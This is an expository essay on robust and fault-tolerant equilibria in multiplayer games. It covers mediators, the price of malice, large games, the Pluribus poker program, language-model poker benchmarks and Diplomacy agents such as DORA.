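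Honest bidding in a second-price auction meets even the strictest version of fault tolerance. When Ben bids 9.9, Ann still has no better bid, but her gain falls from 4 to 0.1. Fault tolerance preserves her reason to bid honestly but doesn't protect her payoff.

Eliaz therefore also requires a planner's rules to keep the outcome acceptable even if up to *k* players do not behave as expected. He proves that this is possible for a broad class of goals if there are at least three players and *k* is less than *n*/2 − 1, where *n* is the number of players. This condition ensures that one ordinary player and all the faulty players together never form a majority. With ten players, it allows up to three faulty ones.

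Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern separated the two kinds of protection in 2006:

- A list of strategies is *k-resilient* if no group of up to *k* players can gain by deviating together.
- It is *t-immune* if no group of up to *t* players can make anyone outside the group worse off, whatever the group does.
- It is *(k,t)-robust* if it is both.

A Nash equilibrium is (1,0)-robust, so it may not hold if two players deviate together. In an example from Halpern, everyone picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each gets 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two get 2 and the rest get nothing. Otherwise, everyone gets nothing. When all pick 0, no player gains by switching to 1 alone, but any two gain by switching together.

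In Halpern's bargaining game, staying at the table has the opposite weakness. It is *k*-resilient for every *k*, because anyone who leaves gets 1 instead of 2. But it isn't even 1-immune, because if one player leaves, everyone who stays gets 0.

The game has another equilibrium, in which everyone leaves and gets 1. If some players stay instead, they get 0 and the others still get 1. This equilibrium is immune to any number of players who behave oddly, but it gives each player half as much as the first one.

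Players can sometimes gain immunity without lowering anyone's payoff. In MacQueen and Wright's game of attack and defence, if Ann defends instead of relaxing, everyone still gets 0, the strategies are still an equilibrium, and no deviation by one or two players can hurt the rest.

The hand-raising game falls in between. Alice's pure equilibrium isn't 1-immune, because Bob can stop her from winning. The quasi-strict equilibrium, in which she and Charlie toss coins, is 1-immune but halves her chance of winning. It also isn't 1-fault-tolerant, because if Charlie always raised his hand, Alice could win every time by raising hers, and tossing a coin would no longer be her best strategy.

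*Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) rules this out with a stricter definition of robustness. The strategies must be *t*-immune, and they must also remain *k*-resilient no matter what up to *t* odd players do.

### Replacing a trusted mediator

Robust equilibria are easier to find when the players have a mediator they all trust. A standard example is Byzantine agreement, in which a general and his soldiers must decide whether to attack. Some of them may be traitors. The loyal ones must all make the same decision, which must be the general's if he is loyal. With a mediator, the general tells the mediator his choice, and the mediator passes it on to everyone.

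Abraham and colleagues worked out when players can replace the mediator by sending messages among themselves. The answer depends on the number of players *n*, the size *k* of the self-interested coalition, and the number *t* of players with unknown goals:

| Players needed | Quality of replacement | What else the players need | Minimum when *k* = *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | Exact | Nothing | 7 |
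| *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | Exact | Known utilities and a punishment strategy | 6 |
| *n* > 2*k* + 2*t* | Approximate | A way to broadcast to everyone | 5 |
| *n* > *k* + 3*t* | Approximate | Cryptography | 5 |
| *n* > *k* + *t* | Approximate | Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | 3 |

With an approximate replacement, players can gain a tiny amount by deviating. A punishment strategy is a threat that would leave everyone worse off than in the equilibrium, even if *k* + *t* players refused to help carry it out. A public-key infrastructure is a trusted system for checking who sent a message. For each of the first four rows, Abraham and colleagues proved that some games can't be handled with the same tools but fewer players.

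The first row is the most useful when goals are unknown, because it doesn't require the players to know anyone's utility. In the second and fourth rows, each player with an unknown goal raises the requirement by three, while each extra coalition member raises it by only two or one. The ordinary players can predict a coalition member's behaviour from its interests, but they have to prepare for any behaviour from players with unknown goals.

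These results are only about replacing a mediator. They can't make a game robust if it wouldn't be robust with a mediator. At the bargaining table, for example, no exchange of messages can stop a player who is determined to leave.

### The price of malice

Immunity is a yes-or-no test. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) instead uses a game about computer viruses to measure how much damage players do when they want to do as much as possible.

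Each player owns a computer in a grid and can install antivirus software at a cost of 1. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads between neighbours that have no protection. An infected player loses *L*. A player whose unprotected computer is in a connected patch of *m* unprotected computers, in a grid of *n*, has an expected loss of *Lm*/*n*. A self-interested player therefore installs the software only if the patch would otherwise contain more than *n*/*L* computers. Malicious players claim to have installed it but haven't.

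The *price of anarchy* is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The *price of malice* is the number of times larger this ratio becomes when *b* of the players are malicious. Only the ordinary players' costs count. If these *s* ordinary players don't know about the malicious ones, the price of malice grows in proportion to

1 + *b*²/*L* + *b*³/(*sL*),

as Dabrowski (2006), in *A Review of The Price of Malice and the Price of Anarchy*, reports. This holds while *b* is less than about half of *L*.

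Suppose the grid is 100 by 100 and *L* is 100. All players in every second column install the software, leaving 50 separate columns with 100 unprotected computers each. An unprotected player expects to lose 1, the same as the cost of the software, so nobody gains by switching. The total cost is 10,000.

Now suppose four players in the same row, in neighbouring protected columns, are lying. Their computers connect five unprotected columns into a patch of 504 computers, where each of the 500 ordinary players expects to lose 5.04. The total cost rises to about 12,000, or to about 175,600 with 40 liars. Ten times as many liars do about eighty times as much extra damage because they put more players at risk and increase the risk to each one.

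The total cost can be lower than when everyone is honest if ordinary players know how many liars there are, but not who they are, and prepare for the worst. If this leads five more players in each unprotected column to install the software, each of these columns is split into pieces of at most 16 computers, and four liars can connect no more than 84. Even with the liars in one row as before, the total cost is about 6,050, compared with 10,000 when everyone was honest.

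Fear helps here because too few players install the software without it. A player who installs it in the middle of a column protects the others but pays the whole cost. Moscibroda and colleagues call the possible improvement the *fear factor* and prove that in this game it can't exceed 48/√π, or about 27, however many players there are. The actual improvement may be much smaller.

Schmid (2007) suggests in *On the Impact of Malicious Players in Distributed Systems* that designers might use the threat of malicious players to encourage cooperation. But the benefit comes from the ordinary players' caution. In the example, the same precautions without any liars would lower the cost slightly further, to about 6,000. A subsidy for antivirus software could have the same effect without the risk. However, Schmid (2008) points out in *Dynamics and Cooperation* that subsidies and fines don't work on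 the malicious players themselves. Often the only remedy is to keep them out or keep their numbers small.

Babaioff and colleagues criticise the price of malice because it treats each ordinary player as acting as if all the malicious players were attacking it personally, and because it may compare worst cases from two different versions of the game. They instead measure how much the average delay in a single traffic network changes when a malicious player takes control of a small share of the traffic.

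They still found that malice sometimes helps the other players, which they call the *windfall of malice*. They illustrate it with a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which players can also inspect, hurting themselves and anyone who defects. A malicious player will inspect, so the other two may cooperate and end up better off. *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (2008) also found windfalls in a model where each player has a known probability of being malicious.

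A malicious player can also make behaviour harder to predict. Without one, traffic games of this kind always have a pure equilibrium, but Babaioff and colleagues show that a single malicious player can eliminate it. There is still always an equilibrium in which only the malicious player randomises.

### Why large games can be safer

A player with unmodelled goals does less damage if each player has little effect on the others. *Large Robust Games* (Kalai, 2004) showed that this limited influence makes equilibria in many large games unusually stable. They hold even if players move one after another, learn about others' choices, make commitments or revise their own choices.

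Gradwohl and Kalai (2021), in *Large Games*, explain the result with a game about staying at home during a pandemic. Staying at home is worth *h*, and going out is worth 1 minus the fraction of other players who go out. If *h* is 0.4, in one equilibrium each player goes out with probability 0.6. In a large population, almost exactly 60 per cent will go out, so players who learn what the others did have little reason to regret their choices.

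In the same game, an odd player has less effect when the group is larger. Suppose there are 1,000 other players, and ten of them always go out. The expected fraction outside rises from 0.6 to 0.604, and the value of going out falls from 0.4 to 0.396. If there are only two other players and one always goes out, the value falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

Gradwohl and Kalai report two general results about approximate fault tolerance, in which players can gain only a small amount by changing strategy. If no player has much effect on another's payoff, every equilibrium tolerates a number of odd players that grows in proportion to *n*. If payoffs depend only on how many players choose each action, at least one equilibrium tolerates a number that grows at least in proportion to √*n*.

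Having many players does not by itself limit the damage one player can do. If one player leaves the bargaining table, every other player loses 2, whether there are three players or a thousand. The game's payoffs depend only on how many players leave, so it must have a tolerant equilibrium when *n* is large, but in that equilibrium everybody leaves.

Kalai's theorem also requires the players' types to be independent. Gradwohl and Kalai give an example in which each player has a two-thirds chance of caring about a television programme. Those who care will stay at home if it is good and go out if it is bad. The others don't know whether it is good, and they want to go out only if most people stay at home. However many players there are, those who don't care about the programme can't tell whether the streets will be crowded or empty. Many copies of one AI model with the same unusual goal would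 be correlated in a similar way.

### Is immunity too much to ask?

Halpern acknowledges that games don't generally have a (*k*,*t*)-robust equilibrium unless only a Nash equilibrium is required. A kingmaker may make immunity impossible. For example, when Ann faces nim piles of 1 and 2, she alone decides whether Ben or Cal wins. Any list of strategies gives Ben or Cal some chance of winning, and Ann can take that chance away, so no list is 1-immune.

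Competition for a scarce item causes the same problem. In the threshold auctions designed to prevent free spite, a bidder who is offered an item first can still buy it for more than it is worth to him, which deprives the next bidder of a gain. An immune auction would have to prevent this too.

One response is to count only deviations that reduce the deviator's payoff slightly or not at all. Aradhye and colleagues' stricter condition covers only those that leave the payoff unchanged, and a designer could also include those that reduce it by up to a set amount. Such a limit is reasonable if players mainly want what the rules award. But a player with an unknown goal may not care about losing money or points, so even a large loss may not deter it. For this reason, immunity covers deviations regardless of how much the deviator loses.

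Another response is to limit the damage instead of ruling it out. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) defines *(t,r)-immunity*, under which up to *t* odd players can lower anyone else's payoff by at most *r*. Ordinary immunity is the case where *r* is 0. MacQueen and Wright's vulnerability is the smallest *r* that limits one player's loss when all the others may deviate. In a large game where changing one player's action can lower another's payoff by at most *d*, *t* odd players can lower it by at most *td*. The pandemic game therefore easily satisfies *(t,r)*-immunity for small *r*, while staying at the bargaining table satisfies it only if *r* is at least 2.

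Choosing between a safe equilibrium and one with a higher payoff still requires an estimate of how common odd players are. Suppose each of the other 99 players at a table of 100 leaves with independent probability *p*. Staying is worth 2(1 − *p*)⁹⁹ on average and leaving is worth 1, so staying is better only if *p* is below about 0.7 per cent, compared with 29 per cent at a table of three. To be 95 per cent confident that *p* was below 0.7 per cent, a player would have to watch about 430 others make the same choice with none leaving. Even then, the estimate would apply only to players drawn from the same population.

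## What six-player poker showed and did not test

Poker offers the best-known evidence on how a program performs against several opponents without guaranteed results. In 2019, Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker. Its learning method may not find an equilibrium when there are more than two players, and even an equilibrium strategy wouldn't have protected it from losing. The victory's implications for spoilers depend on how Pluribus learned to play and what its opponents wanted.

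### Learning from regret

Pluribus learned through self-play, using a method from 2007 called *counterfactual regret minimization*. A player's regret for an action is how much more it would have earned by taking that action instead of the one it chose. Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, explains the underlying rule, regret matching. The player adds up its regret for each action over all past rounds and ignores any negative totals. It then picks each action with a probability proportional to that action's total.

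Suppose Ann throws rock and Ben throws paper, so she scores −1. Paper would have scored 0 and scissors 1, so her regret is 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round she throws paper with probability ⅓ and scissors with probability ⅔.

Poker has far too many complete strategies for a program to keep a total for each one. Counterfactual regret minimization instead keeps a total for each action at each decision point, which consists of the cards and bets that the player can see. All players start by choosing at random, and the program then repeats these steps:

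1. At each decision point, it works out what each action would earn on average if the player had tried to get there and the others kept to their current strategies.
2. It subtracts what the player's current strategy earns there and adds the difference to the action's total.
3. It uses regret matching to set new probabilities.
4. It updates a running average of all the strategies so far.

With regret matching, average regret per round is at most *D*√*A*/√*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, *A* is the number of actions and *D* is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, this bound is about 0.035 after 10,000 rounds.

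In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low regret, their average strategies form an approximate equilibrium. Suppose Ann has earned an average of *v* per round and neither player's average regret is above *ε*. Ann's low regret means that no strategy could have earned her more than *v* + *ε* against Ben's average strategy. Ben's low regret means that no strategy of his could have held her average strategy below *v* − *ε*. So if both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2*ε* per round by switching to another strategy alone.

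This argument fails when Cal joins. Ben's and Cal's low regret concerns their own payoffs, so it no longer guarantees Ann a minimum payoff. Averaging their strategies separately can also hide patterns in how they play together. If Ben and Cal tend to bluff in the same rounds, the averages won't show it, and Ann's best reply to the averages may differ from her best reply to their actual play.

The method's average regret still shrinks towards zero in any finite game, and Gibson proved that, under certain conditions, it also stops using *iteratively strictly dominated* actions. An action is strictly dominated if some alternative earns the player more whatever the others do. Removing such actions for every player may leave further actions strictly dominated, and the method stops using those too. But this doesn't restrain a kingmaker, because her options all earn her the same, so none strictly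 dominates another. Ganzfried and colleagues add that only a very small fraction of actions in full Texas hold'em are dominated.

### Three-player programs before Pluribus

Abou Risk and Szafron (2010), in *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents*, tried the method on three-player games despite the missing guarantee. They computed how much each player could gain by switching to its best reply, to check whether the strategies formed an equilibrium. In Kuhn poker the average gain was less than 0.002 of the opening stake per hand, so the strategies were very close to an equilibrium. In Leduc hold'em, a slightly larger game with two betting rounds and a shared card, each player could gain between 0.11 and 0.13, so the method had not found an equilibrium.

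Abou Risk and Szafron's programs for three-player Texas hold'em still took first and second place in the 2009 computer poker competition, and a later program by Gibson won the three-player events in 2012. They also tested their programs against three programs that ignored their cards. One always raised, one always called, and one, named Probe, chose randomly between raising and calling.

Two of Abou Risk and Szafron's programs, one of them the 2009 champion, won every matchup except the one against the always-raiser and Probe together. In that matchup they lost 636 and 725 thousandths of a *big blind* per hand (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet that serves as poker's unit of account). They would have lost only 500 thousandths by folding every hand. But the matchup could be won, because another of the researchers' programs, which could tell only whether its hand was above or below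 average, won 734 thousandths per hand against the same pair.

The card-blind programs weren't designed to hurt other players, and they lost heavily in most other matchups. This result is still some of the most relevant early evidence about spoilers, because it shows that a program that beats opponents playing to win can do worse than not playing at all when it faces two that aren't.

Ganzfried and colleagues' equilibrium strategy beat a more conventional pool of opponents, made up of student programs, at Kuhn poker. The strategy won about 281,000 chips, compared with 254,000 for the runner-up, but one student program lost about 956,000, so much of the available profit came from that one weak player.

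### How Pluribus chooses what to do

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares up to five others, which appear in stages between four rounds of betting. In the no-limit version, a player can bet any amount up to all of its chips.

Pluribus first computed a *blueprint*, a rough strategy for the whole game, by playing against itself for eight days. It used no data from human games, and Brown and Sandholm estimated the computing cost at about $144. To make the problem manageable, the program treated similar hands as identical and considered at most 14 bet sizes at a time.

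During a match, Pluribus mostly follows the blueprint in the first betting round and then searches for a better strategy. The search often stops before the end of the hand, so it needs an assumption about how the players will act after that point. Assuming that everyone will follow one fixed strategy can make Pluribus easy to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, if Ann assumes that Ben will always randomise evenly, throwing rock every time looks as good as any other strategy, but Ben can then switch to paper and win.

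Pluribus therefore lets every remaining player choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint. Each of the other three multiplies the blueprint's probability of a different action (folding, calling or raising) by five, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The search looks for play that still does well when opponents can switch among these strategies.

This gives Pluribus some protection against opponents who are unusually cautious or aggressive, but the search still assumes that they choose whichever strategy earns them the most chips. Pluribus also estimates opponents' cards by assuming that they have played the strategy it computed. A player who raised only to hurt someone else would therefore make those estimates wrong. Pluribus wouldn't correct the error over time, because it doesn't adapt to its opponents.

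### The matches against professionals

In the first match, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. After an adjustment to reduce the effect of luck, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand ($4.80 with a $100 big blind), with a standard error of 25 thousandths.

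Brown and Sandholm calculated that a program with no advantage would have had a 2.8 per cent chance of doing at least this well. The size of the advantage is much less certain, since a conventional 95 per cent range runs from just below zero to about 97.

In the second match, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The program won by an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. The copies couldn't deliberately collude, because they didn't adapt their play and had no information about who their opponents were.

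Neither match was designed to detect kingmaking. In the first, luck affected the professionals' individual results too much to tell whether one had helped or hurt another. The second compared the human's result with the average result of the copies, so chips the human moved from one copy to another would have cancelled out.

### How the organisers discouraged spoilers

The supplement to Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) describes several precautions in the first match. The professionals played under aliases, though the organisers didn't disguise Pluribus. The organisers also asked the professionals not to collude or uncover one another's identities. Each alias stayed the same throughout the match, so a player could still develop a grudge.

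The pay also gave players a reason to protect their own winnings. Each received $(1 + 0.005*X*) per hand, where *X* was the player's luck-adjusted winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, limited to the range −120 to 120. Pay ranged from $0.40 to $1.60 per hand. A professional who gave up 20 thousandths per hand to hurt a rival would have lost 10 cents per hand, or $500 over 5,000 hands.

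Beyond those limits, a player's own results had almost no further effect on pay, so a professional who was losing badly enough could have become nearly indifferent to how the rest of the match went for them. But the organisers didn't reveal the adjusted results until the match was over, so players couldn't be sure they had reached a limit.

The pay couldn't discourage transfers that cost nothing, like the one available to player 2 in Kuhn poker. Only the aliases, the request not to collude and the players' own lack of interest made those less likely. In the second match, each of the two humans earned $2,000, and the one who did better earned another $2,000. Rewarding rank can encourage sabotage, but the two played separately and couldn't affect each other.

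These were sensible precautions for a test of poker skill. The matches are good evidence that a program without a theoretical guarantee can beat experts who are each trying to win chips, but they show almost nothing about how it would do against a player with a different goal.

### Is poker forgiving, or did everyone want to win?

One explanation for Pluribus's success is that poker seldom stays a multiplayer game for long. Once only two players remain in a hand, whatever one wins from then on, the other loses. When Abou Risk and Szafron had four programs each play against copies of itself, a player folded in the first betting round in between 52 and 70 per cent of three-player hands. Brown and Sandholm note that good play in six-player poker means folding most starting hands at the first opportunity.

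The other explanation is that Pluribus's opponents wanted to win. The matches can't be used to tell the two explanations apart, because the professionals both folded often and cared about their chips. But the first explanation partly depends on the second, since people fold weak hands to save chips. The always-raiser and Probe never folded, so whenever one of Abou Risk and Szafron's programs stayed in a hand with them, it faced both until the end. A spoiler could also refuse to fold, which would keep a hand from shrinking to two players.

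Another experiment by Abou Risk and Szafron suggests that good two-player strategies aren't enough. They gave their programs separate strategies for hands in which one player had folded early, which improved a weaker program but slightly worsened their best one. The evidence is limited because they had to guess which cards the remaining players were likely to hold.

### How a third player's call moves money

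When three or more players remain in a hand, one player's mistake can hurt another who has played correctly. In *Going Too Far & Implicit Collusion*, a post to an online poker group, Morton (1997) gave an example from limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed.

Ann has a pair of kings, and one shared card is still to come. Ben will win if that card is one of the 9 hearts that complete his flush. Cal will win if it is one of 4 cards that improve his pair of nines. Ann will win with any of the other 29 of the 42 undealt cards. She bets, Ben calls, and Cal must decide whether to call or fold. There is no further betting.

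If Cal folds, the 4 cards that would have won for him now win for Ann. If he calls, he adds another bet to the pot. The table shows how calling changes each player's average result, measured in bets:

| Pot before Ann bets | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.12 | +0.21 | −0.33 |
| 6 | −0.07 | +0.21 | −0.14 |
| 7.5 | −0.21 | +0.21 | 0 |

With a pot of 4, Cal's bad call helps both opponents, as people usually expect of a mistake. With a pot of 6, the call is still a mistake, but Ann also loses, and Ben gains what they both lose. With a pot of 7.5, Cal can move 0.21 of a bet from Ann to Ben and still break even.

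Ann and Cal both lose from the call whenever the pot is between 5.25 and 7.5. Morton reached the same conclusion but put the limits at 6.25 and 8.5, because he counted 46 unseen cards, including the four in the opponents' hands.

Another member of the group, Jazbo Burns, generalised the example and called the result Morton's theorem. If no betting remains and every player has some chance of winning, there is always a range of pot sizes in which the last player should fold and the others would prefer him to. Erik Reuter objected that this doesn't mean Ann should always want opponents to fold. If a fourth player were trying for a lower flush than Ben's, that player couldn't win, and Ann would welcome the extra bet. Reuter also pointed out that nobody had shown how often the paradox arises in practice.

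Morton called the effect "implicit collusion", although Cal may simply be playing badly. A spoiler could cause it deliberately. In limit hold'em, a bet at this stage is two big blinds, so Ann loses about 430 thousandths of a big blind when the pot is 7.5 bets. If a spoiler could make Pluribus lose that much in one hand out of nine, it would cancel Pluribus's average profit in the first match. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because Pluribus played no-limit poker.

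### What tournament prizes do to a short stack

Brown and Sandholm reset everyone's chips after each hand, so a chip was always worth the same. In a tournament, players keep their chips from hand to hand, drop out when they have none left, and receive prizes based on finishing order. Maugin and Cazenave (2025), in *SpinGPT*, point out that doubling a player's chips doesn't double their chance of winning a prize, so trying to win as many chips as possible is no longer the best strategy.

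Suppose the prizes are $70 for first place, $30 for second and nothing for third. Ann has 1,000 chips, Ben has 5,000 and Cal has 4,000. A common approximation, the Independent Chip Model, assumes that each player's chance of coming first equals their share of the chips, then applies the same rule to the remaining players for second place.

Now suppose Ben and Cal bet everything they can against each other, with an equal chance of winning. Their average number of chips doesn't change, but their expected prizes do:

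| | Chips | Expected prize before the bet | Expected prize after the bet, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1,000 | $12.00 | $26.67 |
| Ben | 5,000 | $46.67 | $42.67 |
| Cal | 4,000 | $41.33 | $30.67 |

Ann gains more than $14 from a bet she takes no part in, because Cal may go out before her or Ben may be left with as few chips as she has. If she bets her own 1,000 chips against Ben, she needs about a 55 per cent chance of winning to break even. She should therefore fold some hands that would win chips on average.

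Ann is still acting in her own interest, but a program built on the assumption that she maximises chips will misread her play. Researchers have computed near-equilibria for simplified tournament endgames, but a strategy's success depends on how the other players behave. *ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs* (2026) tested a strategy that calculates how the rest of a tournament might unfold. Against two language models, it did better than a strategy using the Independent Chip Model, but it did up to $100.80 per hand worse against mechanical opponents that rarely bet.

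Maugin and Cazenave trained a language model for three-player tournaments using 320,000 decisions by a professional and 270,000 hands from a poker-solving program. But the solver's hands covered only two-player situations after the first betting round. Maugin and Cazenave also tested the model against other programs only in two-player matches, because they knew of no strong program for the three-player format.

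### Language models at the table

Much of the recent work on language models and poker also uses two players. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) found that leading models from early 2026 had improved dramatically but still played far worse than a specialised program that approximates an equilibrium. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models play 900,000 two-player hands. GPT-5.2 came first, winning about 47 big blinds per hundred hands. Newer models may play much better, but a two-player contest can't show how they would treat a third player.

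*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) put seven language models at the same table for 50 short tournaments, a total of 1,000 hands. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips, 15,730, and finished first 14 times. GPT-5.4 finished first nine times and Grok 4 eight times, but GPT-5.4 lost chips overall while Grok 4 won 3,705. Which of those two looks stronger therefore depends on whether we count wins or chips.

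The models had very different styles. The most cautious voluntarily put money into 15 per cent of pots and the least cautious into 32 per cent. The most passive made about 0.7 bets or raises for every call, and the most aggressive made more than 3. These differences could come from different goals, but could equally come from different levels of skill or ideas about how to win.

Singla and colleagues scored nine aspects of play, including bluffing, reading opponents and staying composed after bad luck. The composure score comes closest to measuring revenge, since it tracks whether a model's style changes after an unlucky loss. But it doesn't track whether the model then targets the player who beat it, and none of the other scores measures whether one model gives up chips to hurt another. The models saw one another only under aliases, so they couldn't favour or punish a particular company's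 model by name. With only 1,000 hands, the mid-ranked models were statistically tied, and a small amount of spoiling would have been hard to detect even if the researchers had looked for it.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues told each model to maximise its expected winnings, because it might otherwise reasonably protect its bankroll or play to entertain. This was a precaution, and they don't report seeing either behaviour. In the same project's eight-player game of Werewolf, in which secret teams try to eliminate each other, models were told to put their team's victory ahead of their own survival. Such instructions make the scores a better measure of skill, but the results don't show what the models would pursue if nobody specified a goal or if a user gave one of them a different goal.

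## Rival equilibria, broken promises and punishment in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which players may agree to help one another, which would be cheating in poker. Hardly anyone can advance without help, so a player with no hope of winning usually still has something the leaders want. Seven players each run one of the great powers of Europe in 1901. The map has 34 supply centres, and a power can keep one army or fleet for each centre it holds. Most powers start with three centres, and the first to hold 18 wins.

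All players write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, including another player's. Fleets can also carry armies across the sea. Each unit has a strength of 1, and each support adds 1. Two units of equal strength that try to enter the same province block each other, so an attack on a defended province needs support. In the standard game, players talk before each set of orders, but they don't have to keep their promises. In a version called *no-press*, players can't talk.

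### What a player with one centre can decide

Many games end before anyone reaches 18 centres, so organisers need a way to score the final positions. AI researchers often use *sum-of-squares* scoring, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) did in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. Each player's score is the square of its centre count, divided by the sum of all players' squared counts.

Suppose Ann has 17 centres, Ben has 16 and Cal has 1. The squares are 289, 256 and 1, which add up to 546, so a draw gives Ann 52.9 per cent, Ben 46.9 per cent and Cal 0.2 per cent. If Cal lets Ann take his last centre, she wins and gets everything, so Ben loses 46.9 percentage points while Cal loses only 0.2. Because Cal could instead use his only unit to support Ben's defence, he is a kingmaker with almost nothing at stake.

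Very little spite is enough to change Cal's decision. His loss is 1/256 of Ben's, so he will give Ann the win if he minds Ben's gains just over 1/256 as much as he values his own (an α of about 0.004). A wish to do Ann a small favour or to go home early would have the same effect.

Other scoring rules give Cal more to lose. Under *draw-size* scoring, which *Tournament Scoring* (2020), a series of blog posts, describes, all survivors of a draw get equal shares. In *Scoring systems*, a forum member called teccles (2020) proposed scoring draws in proportion to centres, so that survival would matter to tiny powers. *Diplomacy Tournament Scoring System* uses a softened version of squares in which a player with *S* centres counts for *S*² + 4*S* + 16, and eliminated players are included in the total. If someone wins outright, the winner gets 75 points and everyone else gets a tenth of a point for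 each year played. The last column shows how much spite towards Ben would lead Cal to give Ann the win:

| Scoring rule | Ann (17) | Ben (16) | Cal (1) | α needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 52.9 | 46.9 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Softened squares, after ten years | 47.0 | 42.3 | 2.6 | 0.04 |
| Proportional to centres | 50.0 | 47.1 | 2.9 | 0.06 |
| Draw size | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 1 |

Draw-size scoring protects Ben from Cal but puts Cal in danger. If Ben takes Cal's centre, he and Ann have 17 centres each, and each player's share rises from a third to a half. Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum* describes this incentive to remove minor players from a draw. Under sum-of-squares scoring, Ann would lose almost 3 points if Ben took the centre, so she has a reason to protect Cal.

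Players have noticed these incentives. One forum member, in *Moderate scoring systems*, complained that sum-of-squares scoring gives players with one or two centres almost no reason to fight for survival. Another, in *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring*, argued that small powers then give up and hand someone an undeserved win. *Scoring in Diplomacy Tournaments* gives a first-hand account of a player colluding with another to pick up five or six centres on the last move. Nobody in these discussions counted how often this happens, but the complaints fit the arithmetic. The incentives also matter for AI research, because an agent that learns from sum-of-squares scores has very little to learn from once it is down to one centre.

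### DORA and the lone outsider

Bakhtin and colleagues built DORA to test how far self-play could go in Diplomacy without human examples. It starts from random play. On each turn, one neural network proposes promising orders for every player, and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. DORA then uses regret matching, the rule used in Pluribus, to find an approximate equilibrium for that turn, and trains both networks on the result. A power often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders, so DORA also looks for better ones by changing the orders of a few neighbouring units at a time.

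The first test was a two-player version, France against Austria. Five strong human players, including the one ranked first on a popular website, played 26 games against DORA. DORA scored 87 per cent, or 78 per cent after an adjustment for luck. Its play was superhuman but still far from an exact equilibrium. Another agent, which Bakhtin and colleagues trained specifically to beat DORA, won 90.5 per cent of its games against it.

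In each seven-player game, one copy of an agent plays against six copies of another. DipNet imitates human players. SearchBot imitates them in a similar way but also searches for better moves. A third agent learned from human games and then improved through self-play. The table shows the lone agent's average sum-of-squares score, which would be 14.3 per cent if all seven players were equally good.

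| Lone agent | Against six DipNets | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six human-start agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-start agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

SearchBot is simply better than DipNet, because it does very well alone among DipNets, while DipNet does very badly alone among SearchBots. DORA and SearchBot don't fit this pattern, because each gets less than an equal share when alone among copies of the other. A lone SearchBot gets only 1.1 per cent among DORAs, and a lone DORA gets 11.0 per cent among SearchBots. The same is true of DORA and the human-start agent, which each get about 2 or 3 per cent when alone among copies of the other.

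The best evidence of rival equilibria comes from a second DORA, which Bakhtin and colleagues trained in the same way from a different random start. One DORA scored 7.5 per cent among six copies of the other, and the other scored 3.2 per cent among six copies of the first. A difference in skill could explain only one of these low scores.

Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the agents had settled into incompatible equilibria. Suppose Ann and Ben both have armies next to a province that Cal defends with one unit. Either can take it with the other's support, but the support must match the attack exactly. In one population, Ann always attacks and Ben supports her, while in another the roles are reversed. Each convention is stable, but an Ann from the first population and a Ben from the second will both attack, and neither will take the province. The six players who share a convention can still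 work together, so the outsider falls behind.

The human-start agent got worse at playing with other agents as it trained longer against copies of itself, which supports this explanation. Its score among six SearchBots was 36.3 per cent after 50,000 training updates but only 28.4 per cent after 300,000. When self-play could also change which orders the agent considered during training, the score was 20.5 per cent after 100,000 updates and 18.6 per cent after 300,000. Nobody checked whether any of these populations had reached an equilibrium, and regret matching doesn't guarantee one with seven players, but incompatible conventions would explain the whole pattern.

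The six DORAs weren't trying to hurt the outsider, yet it often ended up with almost nothing. An agent's low score in a mixed group is therefore weak evidence that the others were deliberately spoiling its game. The outsider can also ruin a partner's attack unintentionally by failing to give the support the partner expected.

### Staying close to human play

If people follow only a few of the many possible conventions, an agent that will play with people has to learn those. One method, *piKL*, does this by penalising an agent for departing from human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) developed it further in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. The agent's utility is

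expected score − λ × (distance from human play),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A network that imitates human players supplies the human probabilities. Once the calculation settles down, the agent plays each move with a probability proportional to the human probability times e^(*Q*/λ), where *Q* is the move's expected score.

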